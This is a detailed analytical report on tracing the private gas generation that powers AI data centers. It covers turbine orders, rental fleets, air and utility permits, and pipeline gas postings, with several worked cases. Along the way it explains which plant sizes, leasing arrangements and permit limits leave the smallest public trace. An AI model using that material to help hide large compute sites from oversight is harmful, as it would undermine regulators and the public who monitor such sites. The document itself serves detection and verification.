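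| Annual output | 100 MW order | 1 GW order |
|---|---|---|
| World gas turbine deliveries (24–48 GW, assumed) | 0.2–0.4% | 2–4% |
| GE Vernova gas turbines at the mid-2026 pace (12 GW) | 0.8% | 8% |
| GE Vernova gas turbines planned for 2028 (24 GW) | 0.4% | 4% |
| INNIO engines, 2025 capacity (3.5 GW) | 3% | 29% |
| INNIO engines, expected 2030 capacity (10 GW) | 1% | 10% |

The order for a site would be larger than its load, typically by about 40%, because of spares.

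A 100 MW order is too small to notice in published totals. At the roughly $1 million per megawatt that Crusoe agreed to pay Boom, it would cost about $100 million. GE Vernova's power business took $16.7 billion of orders in the second quarter of 2026 (Turbomachinery Magazine, *GE Vernova's Gas Turbine Backlog Hits 116 GW*, 2026). The 100 MW order would be 0.6% of that total.

A 1 GW order is much more conspicuous, especially if it is all for one type of machine. GE Vernova received orders for 61 aeroderivative turbines in that quarter, and Crusoe's lot of 19 would have been almost a third of them. By Thomas's count, the Shackelford County engines equal about three-quarters of INNIO's 2025 production capacity. The maker has to plan its production around an order that large, so many employees and parts suppliers are likely to know about it. But if a buyer splits the gigawatt among several makers,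 each order may be no easier to detect than a 100 MW order.

Access to customers' names would lower the detection limit far more than better statistics would. Siemens Energy sold 194 gas turbines in fiscal 2025, few enough for a government to ask where each one went. If the company cooperated, the government could follow up an order of half a dozen turbines for a 100 MW site. Tracking engines would take much more work, because there are more makers and many more machines. The work will also grow as factories expand, and tracking new orders would still miss a buyer who leased generators or bought them second-hand.

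## Rented, mobile and second-hand generators

Tracking manufacturers' orders can miss a new site that uses rented or second-hand generators. If the operator rents a generator, the manufacturer's order book shows only a sale to the rental company, perhaps years earlier. If the operator buys a used one, the manufacturer may have sold it a decade earlier. Observers who rely on order tracking will also overestimate how much warning they will get, because an existing generator can be running within months.

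### The machines on offer

Trailer-mounted turbines are the quickest large machines to install. One of the best known is the TM2500, an aeroderivative turbine of about 30 MW made by GE, which later spun off GE Vernova. Crews can commission one in days, according to GE (2017). Four would be enough to power a 100 MW site, and a fifth could serve as a spare.

Rental companies built their fleets for customers who needed power for a season or a few years, such as mines, oil fields and utilities recovering from storms. Drilling and fracking crews often work far from the grid, so oilfield service companies own large numbers of gas engines and small turbines, which several now rent to data centers. Solaris Energy Infrastructure, a Houston company that used to focus on handling fracking sand, entered the business by buying Mobile Energy Rentals in 2024. Archrock, which rents out gas compressors, agreed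 in November 2026 to pay up to $450 million for HiVolt Energy (Pattanaik, 2026, *Archrock to expand into microgrids with HiVolt acquisition*).

Second-hand turbines come mostly from power plants that have closed or no longer run much. Solaris bought a repair and maintenance firm, Global Energy Services Alliance (GESA), in July 2026, partly to find such turbines. According to Solaris's *Q2 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), GESA has worked in more than 30 countries and knows which plants might shut and which have good equipment. Gas is cheap in North America, so a turbine that is too expensive to run elsewhere may be worth moving there. Solaris's executives warned that much used equipment is unsuitable. Nobody seems to have counted how much is usable, and outsiders know less about this part of the supply than any other.

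Retired aircraft engines are another source. ProEnergy overhauls the core of a used engine, leaves off the fan and connects the shaft to a generator. A Boeing 747 has four engines, so one scrapped aircraft with the right engine model could yield nearly 200 MW. The engine's original maker need not take part, in which case the turbine would appear in ProEnergy's order book but not in the original maker's gas turbine orders. ProEnergy's 4% share of the equipment that Thomas identified in June 2026 comes to about 1.1 GW, or some 22 turbines, which is not many to trace.

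### Solaris's fleet and contracts

Solaris is listed on the New York Stock Exchange and must report to investors, so its fleet is unusually easy to follow. It operated about 150 MW in the third quarter of 2024 and 760 MW a year later, according to Solaris Energy Infrastructure (2025). By the second quarter of 2026, an average of 950 MW was earning revenue. After two deals early that year, the fleet totaled 3.1 GW, including machines on order, according to a call transcript from MarketBeat (2026).

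The next table combines Solaris Energy Infrastructure's annual report for 2025, *Form 10-K* (2026), with the August 2026 call. The 660 MW contract appears to be the one listed in the annual report as "over 500 megawatts", since the dates and customer type match.

| Customer | Capacity | Length | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center customer and joint-venture partner | up to about 900 MW | 7 years initially | 2026 |
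| Technology company, signed early 2026 | 660 MW | 10 years, plus an 8-year option | January 2027 |
| Technology company, signed April 2026 | 640 MW | long-term | first site due September 2026 |
| Energy company | about 80 MW | 6 years | already running at 60 MW |
| No customer yet | about 800 MW | | |

These rows add up to 3.08 GW, almost exactly the announced fleet, so going by the company's disclosures, little capacity is left for another large customer. The comparison is approximate because the figures come from different months and Solaris also has smaller customers.

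About a quarter of the fleet, or 800 MW, therefore has no long-term user. Solaris described this capacity by its delivery dates, which suggests that much of it is still on order, so a renter who wanted power immediately could probably get less than 800 MW. But machines do become available between contracts. Some turbines on temporary duty are due to move to another site, and in August Solaris already had more than 70% of the equipment for the 660 MW contract available, five months before payments under that contract begin.

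A 100 MW site with the usual spares needs roughly 140 MW of generators. That is just over 1% of what GE Vernova ships in a year, but more than a sixth of Solaris's open capacity. Solaris's executives told investors about an increase of only 20 MW for the energy customer, so they would probably mention a new 140 MW contract too, though they might well not name the customer.

The business section of Solaris's annual report does not name its largest customer, but it shows that a single data center customer accounted for 88% of the power segment's revenue in 2025 and 96% in 2024. It also lists storage yards for power equipment in Hobbs, New Mexico, and in Southaven and Memphis, where xAI has its data centers. Together, these facts suggest that the customer is probably xAI.

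That customer also owns part of the equipment. It holds 49.9% of Stateline Power, the company the two formed to supply up to 900 MW, and Solaris holds 50.1%. AllMind's *SEI Q4 2025 Earnings Call* describes a 15-year venture, longer than the supply contract's initial seven-year term, and an increase in planned capacity from about 500 MW to 900 MW. An outsider could see from the increase that the site's owner expected to need far more power than before. The customer's share also appears in Solaris's earnings, because Solaris Energy Infrastructure (2026) excludes 49.9% of Stateline's result from the profit it attributes to itself.

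Revenue is a poorer guide to capacity. Solaris's power segment earned about $158 million in the second quarter of 2026, or $166,000 for each megawatt earning revenue, compared with about $141,000 the previous quarter. Most of the difference seems to come from extra services, so an estimate of megawatts based on revenue alone could easily be off by a fifth. In the third quarter, total revenue rose by more than half to $341 million, according to *Solaris Energy Infrastructure (NYSE:SEI) Releases Quarterly Earnings Results* (Kearing, 2026). But this was the first quarter to include GESA, which mostly sells labor and repairs, so the increase could mislead anyone using it to count turbines.

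### Other lessors

Kodiak Gas Services, another listed oilfield company, gives less detail about its fleet. In September 2026, it announced that it would supply 76 MW to a data center in West Texas for six years using about 40 piston engines, with deliveries to begin within months (Kodiak Gas Services, 2026). Kodiak said its customer was a data center operator serving a large cloud company, with a GPU designer guaranteeing the lease, but named none of the three. The region, number of engines and approximate delivery date are enough to start looking for the site.

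Kodiak also disclosed that about half its power fleet was under long-term contract. That half includes the 76 MW, so the whole fleet must be at least about 150 MW, and it is probably much larger because Kodiak has a second data center contract. The other half may also be in use, since short rentals to oil producers would not count as long-term.

Solaris and VoltaGrid, which supplies Oracle's Texas sites, together own or are installing at least 5.4 GW of generating capacity. This is a lower limit for American rental fleets. Order tracking can reveal some of this capacity, because VoltaGrid bought its engines new from INNIO.

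Most companies in this business are private, according to Solaris's annual report, and a private lessor has no general duty to disclose its fleet or contracts. Competition is most fragmented among suppliers of small generators. Aggreko, one of the world's largest rental companies, stopped reporting to stock-market investors when private equity firms bought it in 2021. APR Energy, which rents out mobile turbines, publishes accounts of successful projects as advertising. These can be detailed, but APR chooses which customers to include and when to publish them.

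### Nine turbines in South Australia

Outsiders can learn a lot about generators as they change hands, as APR's best-documented project shows. After a statewide blackout in 2016 and more power cuts in February 2017, South Australia's government wanted emergency generators before the next summer. On August 1, 2017, GE announced that nine TM2500s owned by APR would provide more than 250 MW there, so the model, number, owner and destination were public before the turbines arrived.

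The first generators left Slovenia by ship, so a search of American export records for cargo to Australia would have missed them. Both plants were ready about three months later, in early November. APR Energy's *Case Study South Australia* (2018) gives their total capacity as 276 MW and names the local network company, SA Power Networks, as APR's client.

Five turbines stood at a former Holden car factory in Elizabeth, north of Adelaide, and four at a former oil refinery in Lonsdale, to the south. The state government bought all nine in 2017, according to Open Electricity's *Temporary Generation North*. GE's sales records might still have listed APR as the customer, so news reports and government announcements were a better source on ownership than GE.

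The turbines then stood almost unused for more than a year. Both plants first supplied power on January 24, 2019, when the neighboring state of Victoria ran short, according to Open Electricity's pages on the northern and southern plants. Photographs taken in 2018 would have shown 276 MW of capacity that was serving almost no load. Open Electricity could publish the plants' output every half hour because they fed the public grid, but no such data would have existed for an off-grid plant.

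The next move became public because SA Power Networks, a regulated monopoly, needed a waiver to operate generators. Some of its approvals were due to end around June 1, 2020, and it asked for an extension. The South Australian Government's *Proposed Extension to STCC and STCSC for operation of TGN* (2020), a letter supporting the request, disclosed that Nexif Energy had leased the Elizabeth turbines for 25 years and would move them to Snapper Point, near Adelaide's port. The letter refers to approvals and licenses from four bodies, including the energy market operator and the environmental regulator, and any of the four could have told an investigator where the turbines were.

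The four Lonsdale turbines went to Bolivar, north of Adelaide, under a lease to Infigen Energy, which Iberdrola later bought. By 2022 both sets had moved. In five years, a manufacturer, a rental company, a government, a network operator and two power companies had been involved with the nine machines, but the manufacturer had needed to sell them only once.

This was an easy case because the owner was a government that wanted voters to know about the turbines, and the plants sold power into a public market. A private company moving five TM2500s to an off-grid site would have no reason to announce it and would not need a waiver for a network monopoly. The move would still create shipping records and require trucks and crews.

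### Traces that survive a lease

A lessor usually knows more about the user than a manufacturer does, because the lessor still owns the machine and wants it back in working order. Solaris also now runs many of the plants it supplies. Its 660 MW contract covers operation and maintenance, and the April contract includes buying and delivering the natural gas. For those sites, one company will have records of the location, running hours and fuel purchases, which together nearly replace the utility records that are missing when a site generates its own power. A regulator that could demand these records might learn more about a rented plant than about one the operator had bought outright.

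Rented machines need regular overhauls too. An aeroderivative turbine typically needs major work on its hottest parts after about 25,000 running hours, which a machine running around the clock reaches in just under three years. Relatively few workshops can do this work, and the manufacturer isn't always one of them. Because GESA and Solaris belong to the same group, more overhaul records may end up with lessors and repair firms. GESA also services machines that other companies own, so its records could cover plants that Solaris never supplied.

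Moving the machines may also leave a record in road permits. Kodiak's West Texas contract, for example, involves transporting about 40 engines. Air permits are less dependable, because American regulators have disagreed about whether temporary turbines need them. Satellite images of a lessor's yard might show trailers leaving, but not where they went.

This works much better for large sites than for small ones. A 10 MW site could run on fewer than ten engines of the size Kodiak uses. A private lessor could supply them from stock, and even a publicly listed one might consider the contract too small to mention. At that scale, company filings are nearly useless, and an investigator would need the lessor's customer list.

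Investor disclosures and resale restrictions are also little help against a state with its own machines. A state-owned lessor can move turbines between sites without telling investors, and a state can ignore restrictions on resale. Siemens sold four large gas turbines to a Russian state-owned company for a power plant at Taman, in southern Russia. In July 2017 it said that the turbines had gone to Crimea instead, in breach of the contract. Siemens had known the buyer and the model but had the wrong site. The turbines were still too big and too closely watched to disappear, and they were discovered before the Crimean plants began operating, but five trailer-mounted turbines would have been much harder to track.

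## Permits and other public records

In the United States, anyone who builds a private power plant normally needs land-use approval and then an air pollution permit. The applications are public and often give the make, number and location of the generators. They are inexpensive to obtain, and much of the information is available before the plant starts running. But these records exist only if the operator applies, so they may not reveal plants whose operators ignore the law.

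The next table lists the main records roughly in the order they appear. Size limits vary by state, and the last two records generally leave out off-grid plants.

| Record | Usual timing | What an analyst can learn | Plants covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoning, site plan and building permits | A year or more before power | Location, layout, generator pads, fuel tanks | Depends on the county |
| Utility commission or siting approval | Before construction | Owner, capacity, sometimes the customer | Varies by state; 50 MW and up in Ohio |
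| Air construction permit | Before installation | Models, number of units, fuel, emission limits | Most sizes, with fuller review for large emitters |
| Stack test | Within about six months of start-up | Measured emissions and output during the test | Units with a test requirement |
| Operating permit and annual reports | From about a year after start-up | Yearly hours, fuel and emissions | Usually plants that could emit 100 tons of a pollutant a year |
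| Federal generator inventory | Yearly | Capacity, type and location of each generator | 1 MW and up, if connected to the grid |
| Hourly emissions data | Quarterly | Fuel use and emissions, hour by hour | Above 25 MW, mostly plants that sell power |

### Local approvals and air permits

A site plan filed with a county can show a generator yard or gas line long before either is in use, but some places require much less of developers than others. Texas has the most planned private generation, and its counties have very little zoning power outside city limits. Thomas found that some developers in Wyoming choose existing industrial parks to avoid an 18-month state siting review. In 2025, Ohio created a 45-day approval process for behind-the-meter plants, with no public notice, no hearing and no required consultation with local officials.

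The air construction permit is usually the most informative document. Thomas found that air permits often list turbine models and capacities that developers leave out of their press releases. At Crusoe's Goodnight campus in Texas, planned for Google, permits showed 13 turbines from ProEnergy and seven from Dynamis Power Solutions. Applicants can ask regulators to withhold trade secrets, but the Clean Air Act does not let the EPA treat emission data as confidential.

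The biggest projects are easy to find in permit records. *Data Center Developers in Texas Plan Massive New Gas Power Projects* (Baddour, 2026) reports that Pacifico Energy's GW Ranch plant in Pecos County, Texas, received the country's largest air pollution permit of the year. Searching by company name can still fail, however. Qiang and colleagues attribute the Southaven turbine fleet to MZX Tech LLC, a name that doesn't show the connection to SpaceXAI. Searching by county and turbine model would work better.

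On May 11, 2026, EPA proposed letting developers begin some site work before they have an air permit, according to Sidley's *EPA Proposal Could Reduce New Source Review-Related Delays for Major Construction Projects* (2026). The work could include concrete pads, utility lines and certain building shells, according to Gibson Dunn's *EPA Continues Push to Streamline Clean Air Act Major Source Permitting Process*. If EPA adopts the rule, satellite images could show a generator yard under construction before it has an air permit, and a missing permit would be weaker evidence that the operator was breaking the law.

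### How plant size affects the permit

Regulators sort plants by how much they could emit in a year. A "major source" goes through a long federal review that includes air-quality modeling and public comment. A smaller plant needs only a minor-source permit, usually from the state.

For a new plant of simple-cycle turbines or engines, the construction-permit threshold is generally 250 short tons a year of any one regulated pollutant. The operating-permit threshold is usually 100 tons, and both thresholds are lower in places with polluted air. The next table converts these thresholds into plant sizes, assuming constant output all year and the Southaven inventory's NOx rates of 0.46 kg per MWh without SCR and 0.04 kg with it.

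| NOx threshold (short tons per year) | Turbines without SCR | Turbines with SCR |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 56 MW | 650 MW |
| 100 | 23 MW | 260 MW |
| 50 | 11 MW | 130 MW |

SCR therefore makes a plant less conspicuous in permit files. A 100 MW plant with SCR would emit about 39 tons of NOx a year, and a 10 MW plant without it about 44 tons. NOx alone would not make either a major source, even at the 50-ton threshold, but carbon monoxide or another pollutant still could. Regulators also count what spare generators could emit, unless the permit limits the plant's hours or total emissions.

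Some operators accept such a limit to stay below the threshold. One VoltaGrid permit in Texas caps NOx emissions at 49.97 tons a year in an area where the major-source threshold is 50, according to Axios' *Trump moves to ease environmental rules for data centers* (2026). The figure comes from a notice in which three environmental groups threatened to sue over two Texas projects. The groups allege that companies are dividing or limiting projects to qualify for minor-source permits. An analyst who searches only major-source files will miss plants with minor-source permits.

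Minor-source permits may also become harder to notice. On July 7, 2026, EPA proposed letting states decide whether to announce certain minor-source permits and take comments for 30 days, both of which federal rules now require. *Data Center Permits Draw EPA Rule Pushback* (Jones, 2026) reports that EPA received more than 4,200 comments by the August deadline and had not finalized the rule by October 6. S&P Global reports that commenters on both sides described states' public notice practices as already inconsistent. If the rule took effect, the permits would remain in state files, but analysts would have to search for them more often.

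### The 2026 turbine standards

EPA also changed the national emission standards for new gas turbines in January 2026. The new standards cover turbines whose construction began after December 13, 2024. They took effect on March 16, according to a correction EPA issued in July.

EPA sorts turbines by how much fuel they burn at full load. Its fact sheet *New Source Performance Standards for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026) puts the line between medium and large turbines at 850 MMBtu an hour, or about 77 MW at the average heat rate. A new large turbine must meet a NOx limit of 5 ppm if it burns more than 45% of the fuel it could burn in a year. EPA based that limit on selective catalytic reduction (SCR). Medium turbines, from roughly 4.5 to 77 MW, have a limit of 15 ppm above 45% use and 25 ppm below it. Most turbines at private data centers are in this range, so the national standards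 do not require them to have SCR, though a state permit may.

The standards include a new category for temporary turbines of up to 850 MMBtu an hour, with a limit of 25 ppm regardless of how much they run. The full rule, EPA's *New Source Performance Standards Review for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026), allows such a turbine to stay at one location for up to 24 months, whether or not it is on a trailer. The operator cannot restart this period by moving the turbine around the site, or extend it by swapping in another temporary turbine. A turbine that stays longer loses its temporary status for the whole period, so the operator may have been in violation from the first day.

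An outsider would struggle to check the 24-month limit. Two TM2500s look nearly identical from above, so images could show turbines in the same yard for three years without proving that any single machine had stayed past the limit. The useful evidence is in documents that the operator keeps on site. EPA requires a manufacturer's certificate that the turbine can meet 25 ppm and, for turbines more than five years old, a performance test from the past five years, but it does not require annual tests.

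EPA also exempted turbines that are not major sources from federal operating permits, and it suggested that states could cover temporary turbines with general permits, which set standard conditions for many sites at once. An analyst could then find only a short registration form instead of a detailed application. But temporary turbines are still stationary sources under the rule, and EPA did not exempt them from construction permits.

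### Turbines classed as mobile sources

Some regulators went further and classed trailer-mounted turbines as mobile sources, which need no stationary-source permit. The idea comes from federal rules that can treat a portable piston engine as a "nonroad engine", like the one in a bulldozer, if it stays in one place for no more than 12 months. But EPA has historically regulated turbines, even portable ones, as stationary sources.

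Local practice around Memphis was different. The Shelby County Health Department, which handles air permits for Memphis, held that xAI's first turbines needed no permit if they stayed no more than 364 days. Mississippi set a similar limit for the Southaven fleet, whose planned stay had to be less than 12 months. According to Qiang and colleagues, that fleet operates under a state letter and agreed orders, without a construction permit, an operating permit or continuous NOx monitoring. The fleet had reached about 1.8 GW by July 2026.

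The permanent plant planned for the same site is much better documented. Its March 2026 permit requires SCR and continuous NOx monitoring. An analyst who relied on permits would therefore have known much less about the 1.8 GW already on site than about turbines that were not yet running. The letter and orders were still useful leads, but only to someone who knew to request them.

Whether such turbines can be exempt is now before a federal court in Mississippi, but EPA may settle the question by changing the rules. In September 2026 it was considering a rule to treat some temporary turbines as mobile equipment, a lawyer at the Natural Resources Defense Council told Axios. EPA had already written an exclusion in January that takes effect if it adopts nonroad standards for portable turbines. In October, Environmental Defense Fund's *Coming Soon* still described a proposal to weaken pollution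 limits for data center turbines as forthcoming.

Such a rule would exempt the turbines from construction permits, according to the law firm Clark Hill. Manufacturers would instead have to certify that their turbines met the nonroad standards. A certificate would show that a turbine model was legal, but not where anyone was using it.

### Utility oversight and operating data

A state utility commission may have to approve a power plant before construction, and the case file can include testimony about the customer and its expected load. Off-grid plants increasingly avoid this step. On August 27, 2026, South Carolina's utility regulators voted unanimously to let a $2.8 billion AI data center in Spartanburg County build and run a 457 MW gas plant without first seeking the state's permission, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Behind-the-Meter Wins* (2026). With the usual share of its capacity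 held in reserve, a plant that size could power a load of about 330 MW, or about 250,000 H100s.

The vote removes one potential source of information, but the state's environmental agency should still have a file on the plant, because a utility commission does not decide air permits. That file would describe the generators in detail but would not have to identify who wanted the electricity.

A stack test, in which a crew measures a plant's exhaust at a known output, can confirm that particular machines exist and work. It usually takes place within 180 days of start-up. The tests at Abilene, for example, show that at least seven turbines with SCR had run there, but not how much they ran afterward. Annual reports under an operating permit can show this, but they may arrive more than a year later, and many smaller plants do not need that permit.

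The two national databases are more convenient but generally leave out off-grid plants. EIA's yearly generator inventory covers grid-connected plants of 1 MW or more. EPA publishes hourly data mainly from plants in its Acid Rain Program, whose operators must monitor their exhaust continuously. The program generally covers generators above 25 MW that produce electricity for sale. EPA (2026) announced in July that plants with no grid connection fall outside the program because they neither sell electricity nor have to report to the Department of Energy.

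Two environmental groups dispute this in a September letter, Earthjustice's *Acid Rain Program and “Islanded” Power Generation Facilities* (2026). They argue that EPA borrowed a definition of "electric utility" from an old Department of Energy form that the program never adopted. EPA's example also seems hard to reconcile with its reasoning. The example is a plant of about 500 MW that would power only a data center with a different owner, and a plant owner would normally charge for that electricity.

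At Southaven, the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, has a gas plant 1.5 km from the SpaceXAI turbines. Anyone can look up that plant's hourly emissions, but no public hourly record exists for the turbines. EPA notes that an off-grid plant may come under the program if it later connects to the grid, so some plants could appear in the hourly data years after they start running.

### Cleanview's census

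For its census, Cleanview went through hundreds of permits, filings and press releases, tried to trace the equipment for each project, and checked satellite images for construction. In June 2026, the census contained:

| Status | Projects | Capacity (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 33 | 53.3 |
| Permitted | 16 | 32.5 |
| Under construction | 6 | 1.1 |
| Operating | 4 | 2.0 |

Developers had permits for about 16 times as much capacity as they were operating, so a permit is good evidence of what a developer wants to build but poor evidence that it has built anything.

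Images also filled gaps in the documents. Thomas could not find permits for batteries at Meta's two New Albany plants, but saw storage containers near the generators in the images. Cleanview used images to identify dozens of trailer-mounted turbines at xAI's sites near Memphis, which had 1.5 GW of turbines, three-quarters of all the operating capacity in the census.

The census is less informative about small or secret sites. Its projects average 1.5 GW, and the smallest of Thomas's 15 detailed case studies is 132 MW. This kind of search could easily miss a 10 MW plant with a minor-source permit, an obscure owner and no press release, because the permit might not mention computers.

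### China and state projects

China also publishes environmental records. Its law requires an environmental impact assessment before construction, and authorities must generally publish the full report for projects with the largest expected effects. The environment ministry has a national website for pollution permits, which is easier to search than files scattered among American states and counties. Major polluters must also monitor their emissions and publish data. A gas plant built openly for a Chinese data center could therefore leave a useful record.

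The exceptions are broad, however. China's Environmental Protection Law allows authorities to withhold state and commercial secrets from published assessments, and its law on impact assessments leaves military facilities to the Central Military Commission. The American government can also keep its own projects out of public files by classifying them. The president can exempt a federal facility from many Clean Air Act requirements for renewable periods of up to a year if the country's "paramount interest" requires it.

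A foreign analyst can infer almost nothing from failing to find a permit for a suspected military data center, because the government may never have required a permit or may have classified it.

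## Following gas through pipeline data

A gas plant burns the same amount of fuel whether or not its operator has a permit. If the gas comes by pipeline, the pipeline company measures it for billing. In the United States, interstate pipeline companies must also publish much of this data, which makes it the nearest public substitute for the missing electricity records.

Gas crosses the country in transmission lines, which are large, high-pressure pipes. To supply a new plant, a crew makes a connection to the line (a tap) and lays a smaller pipe (a lateral) to the site. A meter station measures the gas and usually lowers its pressure. The pipeline company hands over the gas at a metered delivery point, which may be at the plant's fence, or miles away beside the transmission line if the customer owns the lateral.

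### What interstate pipelines publish

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate pipelines. The next table draws on eCFR's *Reporting requirements for interstate pipelines*, a section of the federal regulations. Shippers, the companies that pay to move gas, can buy firm service, which is capacity the pipeline company reserves for them, or interruptible service, which it can withdraw when the line is full.

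| Posting | Timing | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Firm contracts | By the first request to move gas | Shipper's legal name, quantity, rate, duration, receipt and delivery points |
| Interruptible service | Daily | Shipper's legal name, quantity, rate, receipt and delivery points |
| Index of customers | First business day of each quarter | Every firm shipper, with maximum daily quantity, contract dates, points and any agent |
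| Capacity | Whenever the company schedules gas | Design capacity, scheduled amount and available capacity at each point |
| Location list | Continuously | Each point's location, direction of flow, connected company and opening date |
| Bypass notice | Within 30 days of the first delivery | Confirmation that the company told the local gas utility and its regulator about a customer in the utility's area |

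An analyst can use these postings to search a wide area. For example, the location list shows which delivery points have opened since 2024, and the scheduled amounts show which of them take a lot of gas. Most postings give amounts in dekatherms, each equal to one MMBtu. A 10 MW site with simple-cycle turbines needs about 2,640 dekatherms a day, which is easy to see if the site has its own delivery point. It is harder to tell what the gas is for, because a factory may take as much gas just as steadily. The analyst has to remove gas utilities, factories and known power plants from the list and then check the remaining locations.

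The shipper's name may not help, because a gas marketer can hold the contract and resell the fuel to the plant. In that case, the location of the delivery point is better evidence. The quarterly index also leaves out interruptible shippers and most temporary transfers of capacity, though both appear in the contract postings.

These records are easy to find but may not stay online. Williams' *Informational Postings*, a web page for one of the company's subsidiaries, has separate links for available capacity, the index of customers and location data. Companies only have to keep contract postings up for 90 days, and each index until the next one replaces it. Anyone who wants a longer history will need to save copies or get the old indexes from FERC.

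### Turning a daily volume into megawatts

A contract list that Energy Transfer (2026) posted for one of its pipelines shows how to read an entry. The shipper is DCP South Central Texas, LLC, and the service code is FT, for firm transportation. The contract runs from September 1, 2010, to December 31, 2026, and allows up to 336,000 dekatherms a day. If simple-cycle turbines burned all of it:

- 336,000 dekatherms per day ÷ 24 hours = 14,000 MMBtu per hour
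- 14,000 MMBtu per hour ÷ 11.0 MMBtu per MWh = about 1,270 MW

As a shortcut, an analyst can divide dekatherms per day by 264 for simple-cycle turbines, 214 for engines or 181 for a combined-cycle plant.

This much gas could supply a very large AI site, but DCP is a gas processor. A neighboring entry gives a delivery point at the inlet of DCP's Eagle plant, which separates valuable liquids from raw gas. Searching for large volumes without reading the names would produce a false lead.

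The contract quantity is also only a ceiling. The scheduled amount is much closer to actual use, because the shipper requested it for that day and the pipeline company agreed to carry it. It can still differ from the metered amount, and the shipper and the pipeline company settle the difference later. Some customers may also take gas without scheduling it, and the pipeline company posts these "no-notice" volumes separately, up to three days afterward.

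Plans for a new delivery point can appear before construction. A pipeline company often holds an open season, in which any shipper can bid for capacity on a proposed line. Tennessee Gas Pipeline's *Binding Open Season for Firm Transportation Service* offers up to 160,000 dekatherms a day on a 2.35-mile line in Washington County, Mississippi, enough to fuel about 610 MW of simple-cycle turbines or 880 MW of combined-cycle plant. A short new line with so much capacity is probably meant for one large customer, but the project's name, Delta Blues, matches that of a power station the utility Entergy is building there for the public grid.

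### Gas deliveries at Southaven

The best public example of this method is the turbine fleet at Southaven, which takes gas from Texas Gas Transmission, an interstate pipeline company. Qiang and colleagues used the company's October 2026 index of customers and its daily postings for the site's delivery point.

The index shows that contracted capacity at that point increased on May 7, 2026. The fleet grew from 1.0 GW in April to 1.5 GW in May, so the contract is independent evidence of the expansion. Under the posting rules, the change should have appeared online by the first request to move gas under the new terms. An analyst relying on the quarterly index would have had to wait until July.

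The site's operator also holds gas transport rights through 2035, although most of the turbines without selective catalytic reduction (SCR) must stop running between March and July 2027. The operator therefore seems to expect to use gas long after the temporary turbines leave. The permanent plant under construction there is consistent with this, since it would burn roughly 330,000 dekatherms a day at full output.

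Qiang and colleagues then used scheduled deliveries from July 13 to September 30 to estimate NOx emissions:

1. They converted each day's scheduled dekatherms into fuel energy.
2. They divided the fuel among the turbines according to capacity and heat rate, counting only units with operating records for June.
3. For units without SCR, they combined the emission rates from stack tests of two similar turbines in California with heat rates of 9, 11 and 13 MMBtu per MWh. For units with SCR, they assumed 2 ppm of NOx in the exhaust.
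4. They divided each day's emissions by 24 to get an hourly rate.

The monthly averages ranged from 181 to 309 kg of NOx an hour, depending on the month and the assumptions. Their separate inventory, based on running hours, gave 216 kg an hour for April to July. The two estimates use different evidence for how much the turbines ran, but they are not fully independent because both rely on similar emission rates.

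An analyst can estimate the fleet's output in megawatts from the NOx range. If the units without SCR burned about five-sixths of the gas, deliveries were very roughly 180,000 to 210,000 dekatherms a day. At 11.0 MMBtu per MWh, that much gas would generate about 680 to 800 MW, or 40–47% of the fleet's average capacity in August and September. June's operating hours implied about 40%, so the gas records support the earlier finding that a turbine count greatly overstates the load.

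The heat rate is the weakest part of this conversion. The operator's consultant listed 8.35 MMBtu per MWh for many of the turbines, while the two tested in California averaged 10.2. At the lower figure, the same gas would generate 22% more electricity. A CO2 estimate doesn't depend on the heat rate, because burning the same deliveries would produce about 400 to 460 metric tons an hour whatever the turbines' efficiency.

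Gas records also help with the dispute over NOx. Gauld and colleagues used satellite data to estimate emissions of roughly 900 kg an hour, far above the gas-based range. To emit that much from the gas delivered, the turbines without SCR would need to produce three or four times as much NOx per unit of fuel as the tested units in California. Longer running hours could not explain the gap, because the turbines would have needed more gas than was delivered.

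Southaven was easy to study because it had its own delivery point on an interstate pipeline and the purpose of its turbines was already public knowledge.

### New Mexico's refusal of a fuel line

A new fuel line can become public knowledge well before any gas flows, because it usually crosses land the plant's owner does not control. Project Jupiter, a data center campus in southern New Mexico, is part of Stargate, according to Funderburk (2026) of the research firm Industrial Info Resources. Its proposed supply line, the Green Chile Project, would run about 17 miles and cost $60 million. FERC filings show a planned capacity of 400,000 dekatherms a day, according to KANW's *NM state land commissioner rejects application for gas pipeline* (2026).

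The federal government approved its part of the route after a 14-day environmental review. The Bureau of Land Management's *BLM issues rights-of-way for Green Chile Natural Gas Pipeline* gives the length across public land (16 miles), the county, the existing pipeline that would supply the gas, and the purpose (serving a data center). An analyst could have found the site from this announcement without having heard of Project Jupiter.

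The route needed only about 0.6 miles of state land, but that let the state's land commissioner, Stephanie Garcia Richard, refuse it. She denied the applications in March 2026 and rejected the developer's appeal in a letter dated July 14 (New Mexico State Land Office, *New Mexico Land Commissioner Garcia Richard Again Denies Request*, 2026). *New Mexico Rejects Gas Pipeline for Oracle's 2.5GW Project Jupiter Data Center* (Oladimeji, 2026) reports that state officials cited water use, CO2 emissions and the small benefit to state revenue. Oracle said the project was still on schedule.

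The line's capacity of 400,000 dekatherms a day gives a rough idea of the plant's size. It could supply about 1.5 GW of simple-cycle turbines or 2.2 GW of combined-cycle plant. Bowling (2026) notes in *New Mexico land commissioner blocks Project Jupiter-related pipeline* that the developers have dropped their first power plan. They now intend to install 2.5 GW of fuel cells. Running all of them on the line's gas would require a heat rate of about 6.7 MMBtu per MWh, which is plausible for fuel cells. An analyst who knew only the line's capacity and assumed simple-cycle turbines would have underestimated the plant's size by 40%.

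The plan was already controversial and nobody was hiding it, but the case shows how many offices a 17-mile pipe can involve. A site beside an existing gas transmission line might need only a short connection across its own land.

### Pipelines within one state

FERC's posting rules generally do not cover pipelines that operate within a single state. This is a large gap because Texas, which has the most planned private generation, also has a large intrastate network.

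FERC tried to close the gap with a rule in 2008. According to FERC's *Order No. 720-B* (2010), the original rule would have required pipelines that delivered more than 50 million MMBtu a year to post scheduled flows at every point with a design capacity above 15,000 MMBtu a day. That is enough gas for 57 MW of simple-cycle turbines. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in 2011. If it had survived, outsiders could probably follow the gas to many of the large private plants in Texas.

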